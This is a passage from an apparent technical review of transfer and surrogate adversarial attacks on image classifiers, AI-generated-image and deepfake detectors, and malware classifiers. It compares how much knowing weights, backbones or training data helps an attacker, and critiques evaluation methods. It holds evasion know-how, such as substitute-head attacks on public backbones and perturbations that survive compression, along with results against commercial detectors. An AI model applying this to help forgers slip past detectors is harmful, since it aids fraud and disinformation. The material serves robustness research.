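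De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, offer an explanation based on the level of detail the attacks change. They trained four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors on the same data and compared the changes that fooled each one. Attacks on convolutional networks mostly changed fine detail, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, while attacks on CLIP-based networks changed coarser patterns, in a grid that matches the blocks into which CLIP divides an image. A change in fine detail has little effect on a detector that mostly uses coarse patterns.

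A test without any attack supports this. De Rosa and colleagues removed more and more fine detail from images and measured how well a convolutional detector and a CLIP-based detector still worked. The convolutional detector needed finer detail to reach similar accuracy.

The separation between the two families is not complete. On ProGAN images, attacks from one family to the other succeeded less than 46% of the time at a small budget and less than 64% at a larger one, so many may still have succeeded. Attacks also didn't always transfer within a family. Three of the four convolutional detectors did not shrink the image in their first layer, and attacks transferred easily among them, although one used a different architecture, ConvNeXt. Those attacks did not work well on the fourth, which did shrink the image. In the *RAID* results, however, the Wang and Corvi detectors differ in the same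 way, and attacks transferred almost perfectly between them. The two studies used different training data and budgets, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces to separate the possible causes of transfer. Each detector used a different combination of six backbones, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of training images. A backbone is the main body of a network, which turns an image into features for the final layers. They attacked only manipulated images, with perturbations of 8/255, and measured the share of correctly detected images that passed as real after the attack.

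With a version of AutoAttack, the success rate was 22.3 percentage points higher when the surrogate and target had the same backbone. When the backbones differed, being in the same broad family, convolutional or transformer, added only 3.7 points. Sharing the same earlier training added 9.4 points. Under another attack, which averages over small rotations, shifts and noise, shared earlier training added 21.3 points, more than the 13.5 for a shared backbone. The "family" of three CLIP-based detectors in *RAID* shares CLIP's training as well as an architecture.

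### When the backbone is public

Many detectors consist of an unmodified public backbone and a small classifier, or head, trained on top of it. An attacker who identifies the backbone can download most of the target's weights. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) call this a "gray-box" attack in *Backbone is All You Need* and test how much hiding the head would help.

Their attacker trains a substitute head on real and generated images. The head places each image close to a point t for its own label, either "this image is real" or "this image is fake", and away from the point for the other label. The attacker then uses PGD to maximise

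‖v − t_true‖ − ‖v − t_other‖,

where v is the altered image's position. This pushes the image away from its true label and towards the wrong one, without using the target's head.

| Backbone | AUC before | White-box AUC, success rate | Substitute-head AUC, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 99% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.32, 62% | 0.49, 56% |

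Keeping the head secret gave CLIP and Swin almost no protection. Against CLIP, an attacker using a substitute head trained on only 100 real and 100 generated images from the target's own dataset still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Without a substitute head, an attack that pushed CLIP's features away from their original values succeeded only 50% of the time, because many of those features have little to do with whether an image is real.

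Musso and colleagues attribute the better DINOv2 result to that network's smoother features. It may also reflect a weak attack, since they used only 14 steps and undefended networks usually lose all their accuracy at this budget. DINOv2 did resist attacks computed on CLIP and Swin, which succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with about 56% for attacks between those two networks.

### Detectors outside the ensemble

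The *RAID* ensemble attack excluded the target detector but included similar ones. The ensemble still contained the Corvi detector when the target was the Wang detector, and two other CLIP-based detectors when the target was the Ojha detector. The results for new detectors are therefore a better guide to what happens when the attacker knows little about the target.

For these tests, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors together and saved the images as a fixed dataset, so anyone can test a new detector on them without computing an attack. They tested nine detectors from outside the ensemble, including four they had trained on D³ themselves. The table gives the results at 16/255.

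| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.85 | 0.75 | 12.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.82 | 0.70 | 14.2% |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27.7% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Seven of the nine detectors still ranked images better than guessing. At the same budget, each of the seven original detectors had fallen to 0.36 or below when the ensemble contained the other six.

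Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial services on 50 real and 50 generated images, before and after the attack. Sightengine's detection rate for generated images fell from 66% to zero, and HIVE's fell from 60% to 44%. Both services labelled all the real images correctly. With so few images, the services can't be ranked reliably, but Sightengine's drop is too large to be chance.

### A test that can only fail a detector

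Eddoubi and colleagues warn that their dataset can only show that a detector isn't robust. A detector that does well may simply have been tested on images ill-suited to attacking it. Its score is an upper bound on its worst-case performance, and that bound may be very loose if the detector is unlike the seven surrogates.

The Cavia detector, which looks at patches of 9 × 9 pixels, held up better than any other against the ensemble, with a drop of 54.7% at 16/255, but its AUC under white-box attack was 0.00. Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, trained a detector of the same design on frames from face-manipulation videos and gave the attacker only its scores. Their attack keeps ten altered versions of an image, combines and randomly changes the best five, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. At a budget of 10/255, it got about 70% of the detected fakes past the detector. The same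 attack succeeded only about 30% of the time against a CLIP-based detector, the type that Musso and colleagues fooled every time when they knew the backbone.

The result also depends on the method used to attack the surrogates. *RAID* includes a version of the dataset made with the Common Weakness Attack, which looks for changes that work on many networks. In a test at 8/255 with the target left out of the ensemble, this attack lowered the Wang detector's AUC by 93.7%, while PGD with the same surrogates and number of steps lowered it by 53.8%. A developer who used only the PGD images could overestimate the detector's robustness.

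Small drops in AUC are hard to interpret because random noise of a size comparable to the attack's perturbations also lowered the AUC of the original seven detectors, by 10% to 16% on average depending on the budget. The drops for the two DINOv2 detectors and ViT-Tiny at 16/255 fall within that range. Eddoubi and colleagues do not report how those three respond to noise, so the attack may have done little more to them than noise would.

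Averaging success rates over single surrogate detectors can also hide a target detector's weaknesses. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks computed on one surrogate succeeded against the target 7.2% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 19.5% with their other attack. The average rose to 64.5% when they counted an image as a success if a version from any eligible surrogate passed. They excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or all of its manipulated training images. The 64.5% figure assumes the attacker can pick the right version for each image, which would mean trying up to 80 versions on the target. An attacker who can send only one should expect a lower rate.

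### What real forgers can do

Carlini and Farid argue that real forgers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who needs a portrait for a fake profile can use any convincing face. If a detector catches 90% of generated portraits, a forger who keeps uploading new ones needs ten attempts on average to get one through, without altering any of them. Ordinary resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers the detection rate by more than ten percentage points. Carlini and Farid still test small changes because attackers find them harder, so success suggests that less restricted attacks would also work.

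Forgers can also change how the generator makes the picture, as Carlini and Farid did with StyleGAN. *TIGA* (2026) does this and reports more consistent transfer than attacks that add noise to a finished image. Its success still depended on the choice of surrogate models. The attack reached 86.3% against the Effort detector with one set of three surrogates, but 67.0% when the transformer DeiT replaced one of them, the convolutional network EfficientNet.

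Recompression works against the attacker when the changes are delicate. Carlini and Farid's smallest changes disappeared when they saved the image as an ordinary PNG file, because rounding to 256 levels erased them. Their attack on the lowest-order bits avoids this, and the altered images could fool the detector even after JPEG compression. Eddoubi and colleagues processed the images from their ensemble attack at 16/255 and measured the drop in AUC again:

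| Processing after the attack | Wang | Ojha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 86.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| Shrinking to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging | 27.4% | 13.0% |

These drops include any harm the processing itself does to detection. Compression removes fine detail, which convolutional detectors need, so it may have weakened both the Wang detector and the attack on it. Results for compressed images without an attack would show how much compression alone harms detection, but the paper doesn't give them.

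An attacker who expects compression can average the gradient over random transformations, the method that broke the random resizing defence. Eddoubi and colleagues did not do this and expected it to reduce the attack's transferability. But Mamede and colleagues' attack with random transformations transferred better than AutoAttack. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the transformations may not be the reason.

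### Detectors that reconstruct the image

Some detectors use part of an image generator instead of a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Many generators work on a compressed form of the image and use an autoencoder to convert between that form and pixels. If a generated image goes through the same autoencoder again, it comes back almost unchanged, while a real photograph usually comes back with larger errors. The detector measures this error and treats a small one as a sign that the image is generated.

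The attacker's aim is then to make the error larger. For an autoencoder A and a measure d of the visible difference between two images, the attacker maximises

d(x + δ, A(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, point out that the usual labels for an attacker's access fit this case badly. A forger who made the image on their own computer already has the autoencoder, and the detector works best when it uses the same one. The forger therefore has white-box access to the most important part of the detector without any leak. The attack altered only the generated images, but it substantially lowered the AUC of all three detectors tested as the perturbation budget grew from 1/255 to 10/255.

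Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three detectors of this general type on images from four generators. White-box attacks at 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly 0%. They then made attacks using surrogate detectors that had a different detection method and were trained on images from the same or different generators. Average accuracy under these attacks was between 49% and 52%. This is close to chance because half the test images were real and the target detectors tended to put every image in the same class. Accuracy is 50% whether a detector labels everything "real", which lets every fake pass, or everything "generated", which catches every fake but rejects every real photograph. A forger would therefore need to know the detection rate for fakes alone.

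Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training on two detectors, and it helped only one. DIRE, which measures errors in pixels, kept between 0% and 3.4% accuracy under attack. LaRE², which measures errors in the image's compressed form, kept 23% to 39% for three generators and 90.3% for the fourth, FLUX. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack changing DIRE's error measurements by about 90% of their original size, which left little for the detector to learn from, while LaRE²'s measurements changed less. For detectors that use CLIP, *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) found that a version with more robust features offered partial protection.

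## Surrogates whose data or training differ from the target's

A near-white-box attacker has the target's training data, although many owners keep such data private. Testers can measure how much this data helps the attacker by rerunning the attack without it, as the PDFrate study did with a substitute dataset. They can also change how the attacker trains the surrogate, for instance by adding or leaving out adversarial training.

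### Photographs from two search engines

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to try transfer attacks on large companies' classifiers but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they therefore designed a test around three ways in which a surrogate can differ from its target: the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance of the classes.

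Each of their classifiers distinguished bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 photographs through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. They trained three architectures on each set, at four class balances ranging from 1:1 to 4:1. They then attacked each of the task's 24 networks with images prepared on each of the 24.

| Case | Same data source | Same architecture | Same class balance |
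|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes |
| C2 | yes | yes | no |
| C3 | yes | no | yes |
| C4 | yes | no | no |
| C5 | no | yes | yes |
| C6 | no | yes | no |
| C7 | no | no | yes |
| C8 | no | no | no |

Only one network exists for each combination, so in C1 the surrogate is the target itself and the attack is white-box. The drop from C1 to C5 therefore reflects losing access to both the data and the weights. The fair comparisons for the data source are C2 with C6, C3 with C7 and C4 with C8, because the attacker lacks the weights in both cases.

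TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM designed to transfer, was the strongest of the seven computed attacks. On the men and women task, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight cases, and it did best where the architectures matched. When they matched, training the surrogate on photographs from the other search engine reduced attack success very little. Most attacks nearly failed when the architectures differed, even if the data came from the same source.

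The test may understate the value of the data. Alecci and colleagues tried budgets of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and a small drop in the success rate is hard to see when nearly every attack succeeds. They also describe removing duplicates within each set but don't mention removing photographs that both search engines returned, so the two sets may overlap.

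They conclude that a surrogate trained on other data can weaken the attack. The statistical test behind this conclusion compares attacks from Bing surrogates on Google targets with attacks from Google surrogates on Bing targets. In both cases the surrogate's data differs from the target's, so the test shows that the choice of data source matters, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker loses by not having the target's own data.

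Class balance had a clearer effect. When a target was trained on 875 images of one class and 3,500 of the other, attacks on images of the rarer class worked regardless of the surrogate's class balance, while attacks on the more common class were very hard. Such a target is already biased towards the more common class, so a smaller change is enough to make it misclassify an image of the rarer one. In malware detection, the malicious class, which attackers want to disguise, is often the rarer one. A success rate averaged over both classes would hide this weakness.

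Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple edits that use no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. On the men and women task, these edits beat the attacks computed on a surrogate in 101 of 336 comparisons, mostly where the surrogate and target had different architectures. Without such a baseline, a tester could credit a poor surrogate with damage that any visible edit would have done.

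Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the scheme to five detectors of manipulated faces, with a budget of 9/255. All five were trained on FaceForensics++. The table gives average success rates on images from that dataset.

| Attack | Computed on the target | Computed on another detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| FPBA, designed for deepfake detectors | 85.8% | 59.9% |

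Losing both the weights and the architecture cost PGD only about 10 points here, a much smaller loss than in the search-engine study.

Serrano and colleagues also report "cross-dataset" cases, which changed the images under attack, not the surrogate's training data. PGD succeeded 65.1% of the time with the same architecture and 66.7% with a different one. With the same architecture, the attacker also had the target's weights, yet did slightly worse than attackers without them. The same happened with FGSM and FPBA, which is a warning sign of a faulty white-box attack. The detectors were also less reliable on the new images before any attack, with an average AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.95. If the attacks reversed the detectors' answers, they would have corrected some existing mistakes, which could explain part of the low success rate.

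### A growing share of the training set

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) give the attacker 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training images. The attacker discards the original labels, has the target relabel the images, and trains a surrogate, a small convolutional network, on the new labels. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in the direction that most affects the surrogate's answer and has the target label the shifted copies too. Each round of shifting and labeling doubles the training set. The attacker uses queries to train the surrogate but not to improve the adversarial images.

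Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured each defence by its improvement,

improvement = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it,

with both networks under the same type of attack. Against the attacker with all the training images, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset.

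The accuracy gained by defending a network can grow as the attacker gets stronger. Suppose an attacker with 1% of the training data reduces an undefended network's accuracy to 60% and a defended network's to 70%, while an attacker with all the data reduces them to 10% and 40%. The gain rises from 10 to 30 points, although the defended network's error rate doubles from 30% to 60%.

One defence, which applies a random series of transformations to each image, improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by at least 12 points against an attacker with all the training data, but gave little or no benefit against attackers with less. A special form of JPEG compression improved accuracy by 13.8 points against the best-informed attacker and by about zero against the others. Yet neither defence works better when the training data leaks. To see how much the data helps the attacker, a tester should compare the defended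 network's accuracy, rather than its improvement, at each share of the training data.

The most effective defence, BUZz, runs several networks on differently transformed copies of an image and rejects the image unless all the networks agree. The attacker in this test could not train the surrogate on rejected images, so rejection also reduced its training data. With eight networks, BUZz improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 66.7 percentage points against one attack by the best-informed attacker, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points.

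### Surrogates that know only some of the classes

An attacker who lacks the training data may not know the full list of classes either. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of antivirus products, which sort malware into families but use very different lists of families.

They trained the surrogate and the target on half of a dataset's classes each, and varied how many classes the two shared. Within the shared classes, they also varied the percentage of training images that the two had in common, from 0% to 100%. Both networks always had the same architecture and the same amount of data. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3, and they measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on images from the shared classes. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of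 overlap. A value of 1 would mean that success rises in step with the overlap, and a negative value would mean that success tends to fall as the overlap grows.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which each have 100 classes, having the target's images consistently helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the attacker tended to do worse with more of them, which Richards and colleagues cannot explain. The correlation of 0.82 measures how regular the pattern is, not how much the attacker's success rate rises, so it doesn't show that the images helped much. On the two 100-class datasets, results also varied more between runs when the networks had few classes in common, which matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

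Part of the problem is that PGD takes the easiest way to fool the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's classes are terrier, beagle and cat, while the target's are terrier, cat and truck. PGD will probably change a picture of a terrier so that the surrogate classifies it as a beagle. The target has no beagle class and may still classify the picture as a terrier.

Richards and colleagues solve this by hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes while computing the change, repeating this with 100 selections at every step, and averaging the results. With this masked attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to the attack's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, while success rose with the proportion of shared images. They suggest that an attacker or a defender run it with few shared classes and no shared images to get a reliable lower bound on the attack's success.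 The bound is reliable only for attackers who know the target's architecture, since every surrogate in the study used it.

Richards and colleagues also repeated the standard test on Mini-ImageNet with adversarial training for both the surrogate and the target. When the two networks shared few classes, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than with ordinary training. They attribute the drop to the target's training, which they say fit one set of classes too closely. But adversarial training could also have caused the drop by making the surrogate better.

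### Defended surrogates against defended targets

Most studies of transfer attacks use surrogates with ordinary training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 transfer and query attacks against eight ImageNet defences at a budget of 4/255 and found that even simple adversarial training stopped most of them. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary network but only 2.17% against an adversarially trained network from 2020.

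Giving the attacker robust surrogates raised success rates by 6.49 points on average. BASES, for example, uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble, and its success rate against the most robust targets rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Anyone can download these surrogates, because researchers publish their most robust networks.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested the same idea with nine attacks and 181 networks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ranked the defended networks by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and used the lowest-, middle- and highest-ranked as surrogates. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average rise in the target's error rate, in percentage points.

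| Targets | Undefended surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Middle | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

In every row, the best surrogate was of the same kind as the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 networks, the strongest attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 points, and the strongest with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. A developer who tests a defence only with undefended surrogates could therefore overestimate the defended network's accuracy under attack by more than 12 points.

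In the deepfake study, Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on images attacked with all three methods, and the success rate fell to 1.1% in what they call a white-box test. But they had prepared the test images on the original, undefended detectors, so the figure is for an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining. An attacker using surrogates retrained in the same way might have done much better.

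Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a more surprising result on ImageNet. They attacked eight large architectures from four smaller ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. These are the targets' average accuracies:

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
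| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Here the adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues stress the 13.2%, but that figure is partly due to the lower starting point. Both kinds of target lost about 51 or 52 points when attacked with these surrogates.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that many networks share. In their example, an ordinary network recognised an ostrich largely by its feathers and the background, while the adversarially trained version relied more on the head, body and legs. Disguising those parts should therefore fool more networks. The example is only an illustration, since it compares a handful of networks on one picture.

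An ordinary surrogate could still work better than an adversarially trained one when it was closely related to the target. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet121. Ordinary surrogates also worked better within the EfficientNet and vision transformer families. This is consistent with *RAID*, where attacks transferred mainly within families of detectors.

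### Where the findings conflict

Djilani et al., Fenaux et al. and Awad et al. all found that defended surrogates work better than undefended ones against defended targets. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry et al. attacked in 2017 showed the same pattern. The weak result for LGV is also consistent. Fenaux et al. found that LGV with undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended ImageNet networks by 1.9 percentage points, close to the 2.17% success rate in *RobustBlack* at the same budget.

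The studies disagree about which surrogates work better against ordinary targets. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues found undefended surrogates about four times as damaging as the middle defended one, while Awad and colleagues found them slightly less damaging than adversarially trained ones. The budgets probably explain much of this difference. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of only 2/255, then attacked with 16/255. Even at 5/255, PGD left their adversarially trained DenseNet121 with 8% accuracy, so their surrogates were easy to fool at the budget of the test. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, which ranks networks at the same budgets they used, and an attacker can't learn much from a surrogate that the attack barely affects. Running both sets of surrogates at 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 would test this explanation.

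Fenaux and colleagues also conclude that a defended surrogate's degree of robustness does not matter. This is consistent with the advantage of defended over undefended surrogates, because it concerns only differences among defended ones. They divided 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks into ten groups by robustness and picked one surrogate from each. For the nine attacks, the correlations between robustness and transfer fell between −0.5 and 0.5. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because with ten surrogates even a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. In the earlier table, the least robust of the three surrogates was also the weakest against defended targets on both datasets.

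The LGV attack continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect removes the robustness that the surrogate's defence provided. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of undefended targets by 89.5 percentage points, four times the average for all nine attacks.

### Hiding whether a model is defended

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, an owner may gain by keeping this secret. Fenaux and colleagues study the question as a game. The owner chooses a defended or an undefended target, the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. These are the payoffs for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

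| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An owner who announces the choice should pick the defended target. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%.

An owner who keeps the choice secret can do better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of an undefended target. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

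58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 points. This holds even if the attacker knows q, as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret. Kerckhoffs's principle permits this, since it allows fresh randomness to be kept secret. An owner who always defends the model gains nothing by keeping that policy secret, because an attacker can work out the owner's best choice and prepare for it.

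On CIFAR-10, the defended target is the better choice against either surrogate under the same attack, so secrecy doesn't help the owner. Openness hurt the owner in 11 of the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two datasets, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the loss from openness was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Effects this small depend on details of the test. Replacing the middle defended surrogate with the most robust one lowers the 36.41% to 36.05%, a bigger difference than secrecy makes. The payoffs also include errors the networks make without any attack, 24.2% for the undefended networks and 28.3% for the defended ones. With a defended surrogate, the attack adds 10.6 points to the undefended networks' error rate and 8.1 to the defended ones', so the undefended target is worth using in this example only because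 it is more accurate when there is no attack.

### Whether attackers have the training data

Richards and colleagues object that transfer tests usually give the attacker the exact training set while hiding the model. They argue that the opposite is more likely in practice, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely release their labelled data. One of their examples is a hospital system that estimates pain from patients' faces. Someone trying to fool it to get drugs could collect photographs of faces, but would have neither the hospital's images nor its definitions of pain.

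A survey of 271 industry practitioners supports part of this objection. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), which reports the survey, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes attackers have information they could seldom get in practice, although every type of attack the study examined was possible for some systems.

Fenaux and colleagues, by contrast, consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat because owners can hide the weights and limit queries, while the training data typically comes from public sources. For example, PDFrate's developers had published the list of its training files. Many owners also start from a public pretrained network and fine-tune it on their own data. An attacker who downloads the same network gets everything it learned from its original training data, even without seeing any of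 the owner's private images.

The two positions apply to different systems, and many real systems fall in between. For example, a company may adapt a public image network to its own private photographs. In a realistic test, the tester would give the attacker the public network and separately collected photographs, then add the private ones in a second run to measure how much a leak would help the attacker. To find the worst case for an attacker who lacks the weights, the tester should provide all the data from the start, however unlikely a leak may be.

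## What the cases share and how to compare their results

The table lists the main results together. A dash marks a figure that is missing or doesn't apply.

| Target | What the surrogate attacker knew or used | Budget | Measure | No attack | Surrogate attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | most features, training data, classifier type | 68 features, any amount | median score of malicious files | 100% | 28% | – |
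| MNIST challenge network | architecture, data, training code | 0.3 | robust accuracy | 98.5% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 challenge network | architecture, data, training code | 8/255 | robust accuracy | 87.1% | 63.4% | 44.0% |
| 100 VGG-19 networks | full recipe, one copy | none, stops at the boundary | success rate | – | 36% | – |
| Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | full recipe, 15 copies | 4/255 | success rate | – | 97.8% | – |
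| Grosse's MNIST detector | training method, similar data | none, smallest change | distortion | – | 5.3 | 2.26 |
| Thermometer encoding | a similar network without the encoding | 0.031 | robust accuracy | – | 67% | 30% |
| Mini-ImageNet, no defence | full recipe | 8/255 | robust accuracy | 76.4% | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Mini-ImageNet, adversarial training | full recipe | 8/255 | robust accuracy | 58.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% |
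| Mini-ImageNet, MAPE | full recipe | 8/255 | robust accuracy | 74.9% | 54.4% | 0.1% |
| Gmail's file classifier | architecture, training code, similar data | 10 bytes | success rate | – | 35% | 90% |
| Wang detector, published weights | the task and one generator | 1/255 | AUC | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| Wang detector, retrained | six other detectors | 16/255 | AUC | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Five deepfake detectors | training data, another architecture | 9/255 | success rate | – | 89.8% | 99.6% |

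A successful attack lowers robust accuracy, AUC and PDFrate's median score, but raises the success rate. Distortion is the size of the change the attacker needed, so a smaller distortion means the classifier was easier to attack.

Only the three Mini-ImageNet rows are fully comparable with each other, because they use the same images, budget, attack and measure. The two challenge rows use the same measure and kind of attacker, but their datasets and budgets differ, so comparing 88.0% with 44.0% does not show which network has the better defence. The two Wang rows have the same architecture but little else in common.

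Comparisons within a row are safer, but some still have problems. The results in the Gmail row come from two different networks, one with published weights and one retrained. For thermometer encoding, the designers ran the surrogate attack and their critics ran the white-box one. Mahmood and colleagues report each defence's improvement over an undefended network, so a reader would have to add the undefended network's accuracy, which they print below their charts, before comparing their results with the table.

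### How close the surrogate attacks came

Dividing the damage from the surrogate attack by the damage from the white-box attack gives a rough common scale. For accuracy and AUC, damage means the drop from the score with no attack.

| Target | Surrogate damage as a share of white-box damage |
|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, no defence | 96% |
| Five deepfake detectors | 90% |
| Wang detector, published weights | 77% |
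| Wang detector, retrained | 74% |
| Mini-ImageNet, adversarial training | 68% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenge networks | 55% each |
| Gmail's file classifier | 39% |
| Mini-ImageNet, MAPE | 27% |

The four targets at the top had no defence against altered inputs. A white-box attacker can fool such a network with a much smaller change than the budget allows, so even a poorly aimed change from a surrogate is often large enough to work. Gmail's classifier was also undefended, but the attack's ten-byte budget was little more than it needed, and the 35% came from a single surrogate. Using more surrogates brought the attack close to the white-box level.

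The measured benefit of hiding the weights can depend heavily on the distortion budget. Against Grosse's detector, with no limit on distortion, the surrogate attack succeeded almost as often as the white-box attack, but with more than twice the distortion. Hiding the weights would therefore have seemed to help a lot under a budget between the two average distortions, but hardly at all under a generous one.

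The attack's success also depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. For the retrained Wang detector, attacks using one closely related surrogate did almost as much damage as those using the detector's own weights, while most other surrogates led to very little. MAPE's share may be low because its varied training probably makes two copies less alike.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum found a similar pattern in published results. Against undefended ImageNet networks, the best transfer attack in their comparison produced an average error rate of 93.48%, and a white-box version of the same attack produced 97.82%. The two averages come from different networks. These networks misclassified roughly a quarter of images without any attack.

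### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

To find out how much knowledge helps an attacker, a tester should change only what the attacker knows and keep the target, inputs, budget, measure and effort the same.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's results for defended CIFAR-10 networks show how a comparison can mislead when the targets differ. They report an average error rate of 47.52% for a transfer attack and 42.13% for a white-box attack, which would mean that an attacker does worse with the weights than without them. Part of the gap is an arithmetic error, since the five transfer results in their table average 42.52%. The corrected average would still suggest that the weights hardly help.

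But the two attacks were tested on different networks. Four of the five networks in the transfer test used the defence from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a network on images that fool other networks. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' method, and the transfer attack raised its error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The white-box attack was tested on twelve networks from RobustBench, which ranks defences by their accuracy under strong white-box attacks.

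Effort is harder to equalise. Researchers often give each attack the same number of steps, but Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* that attackers care about time, not steps. They compared two transfer attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM. SMI-FGSM did slightly better after the same number of steps, but MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

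Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that an attack has stopped improving. They point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. To compare white-box and surrogate attackers, a tester can run both attacks until they stop improving and separately report the compute used to train surrogates, since needing that compute is part of the disadvantage of not having the weights.

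A new attack can also look better than an old one because it has more information. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogates to choose its queries. Its designers had compared it with the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first sent images that fooled the surrogates to the target, then ran the Square Attack on those that failed to fool it.

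| Attack | Used surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | yes | 100% | 117 |

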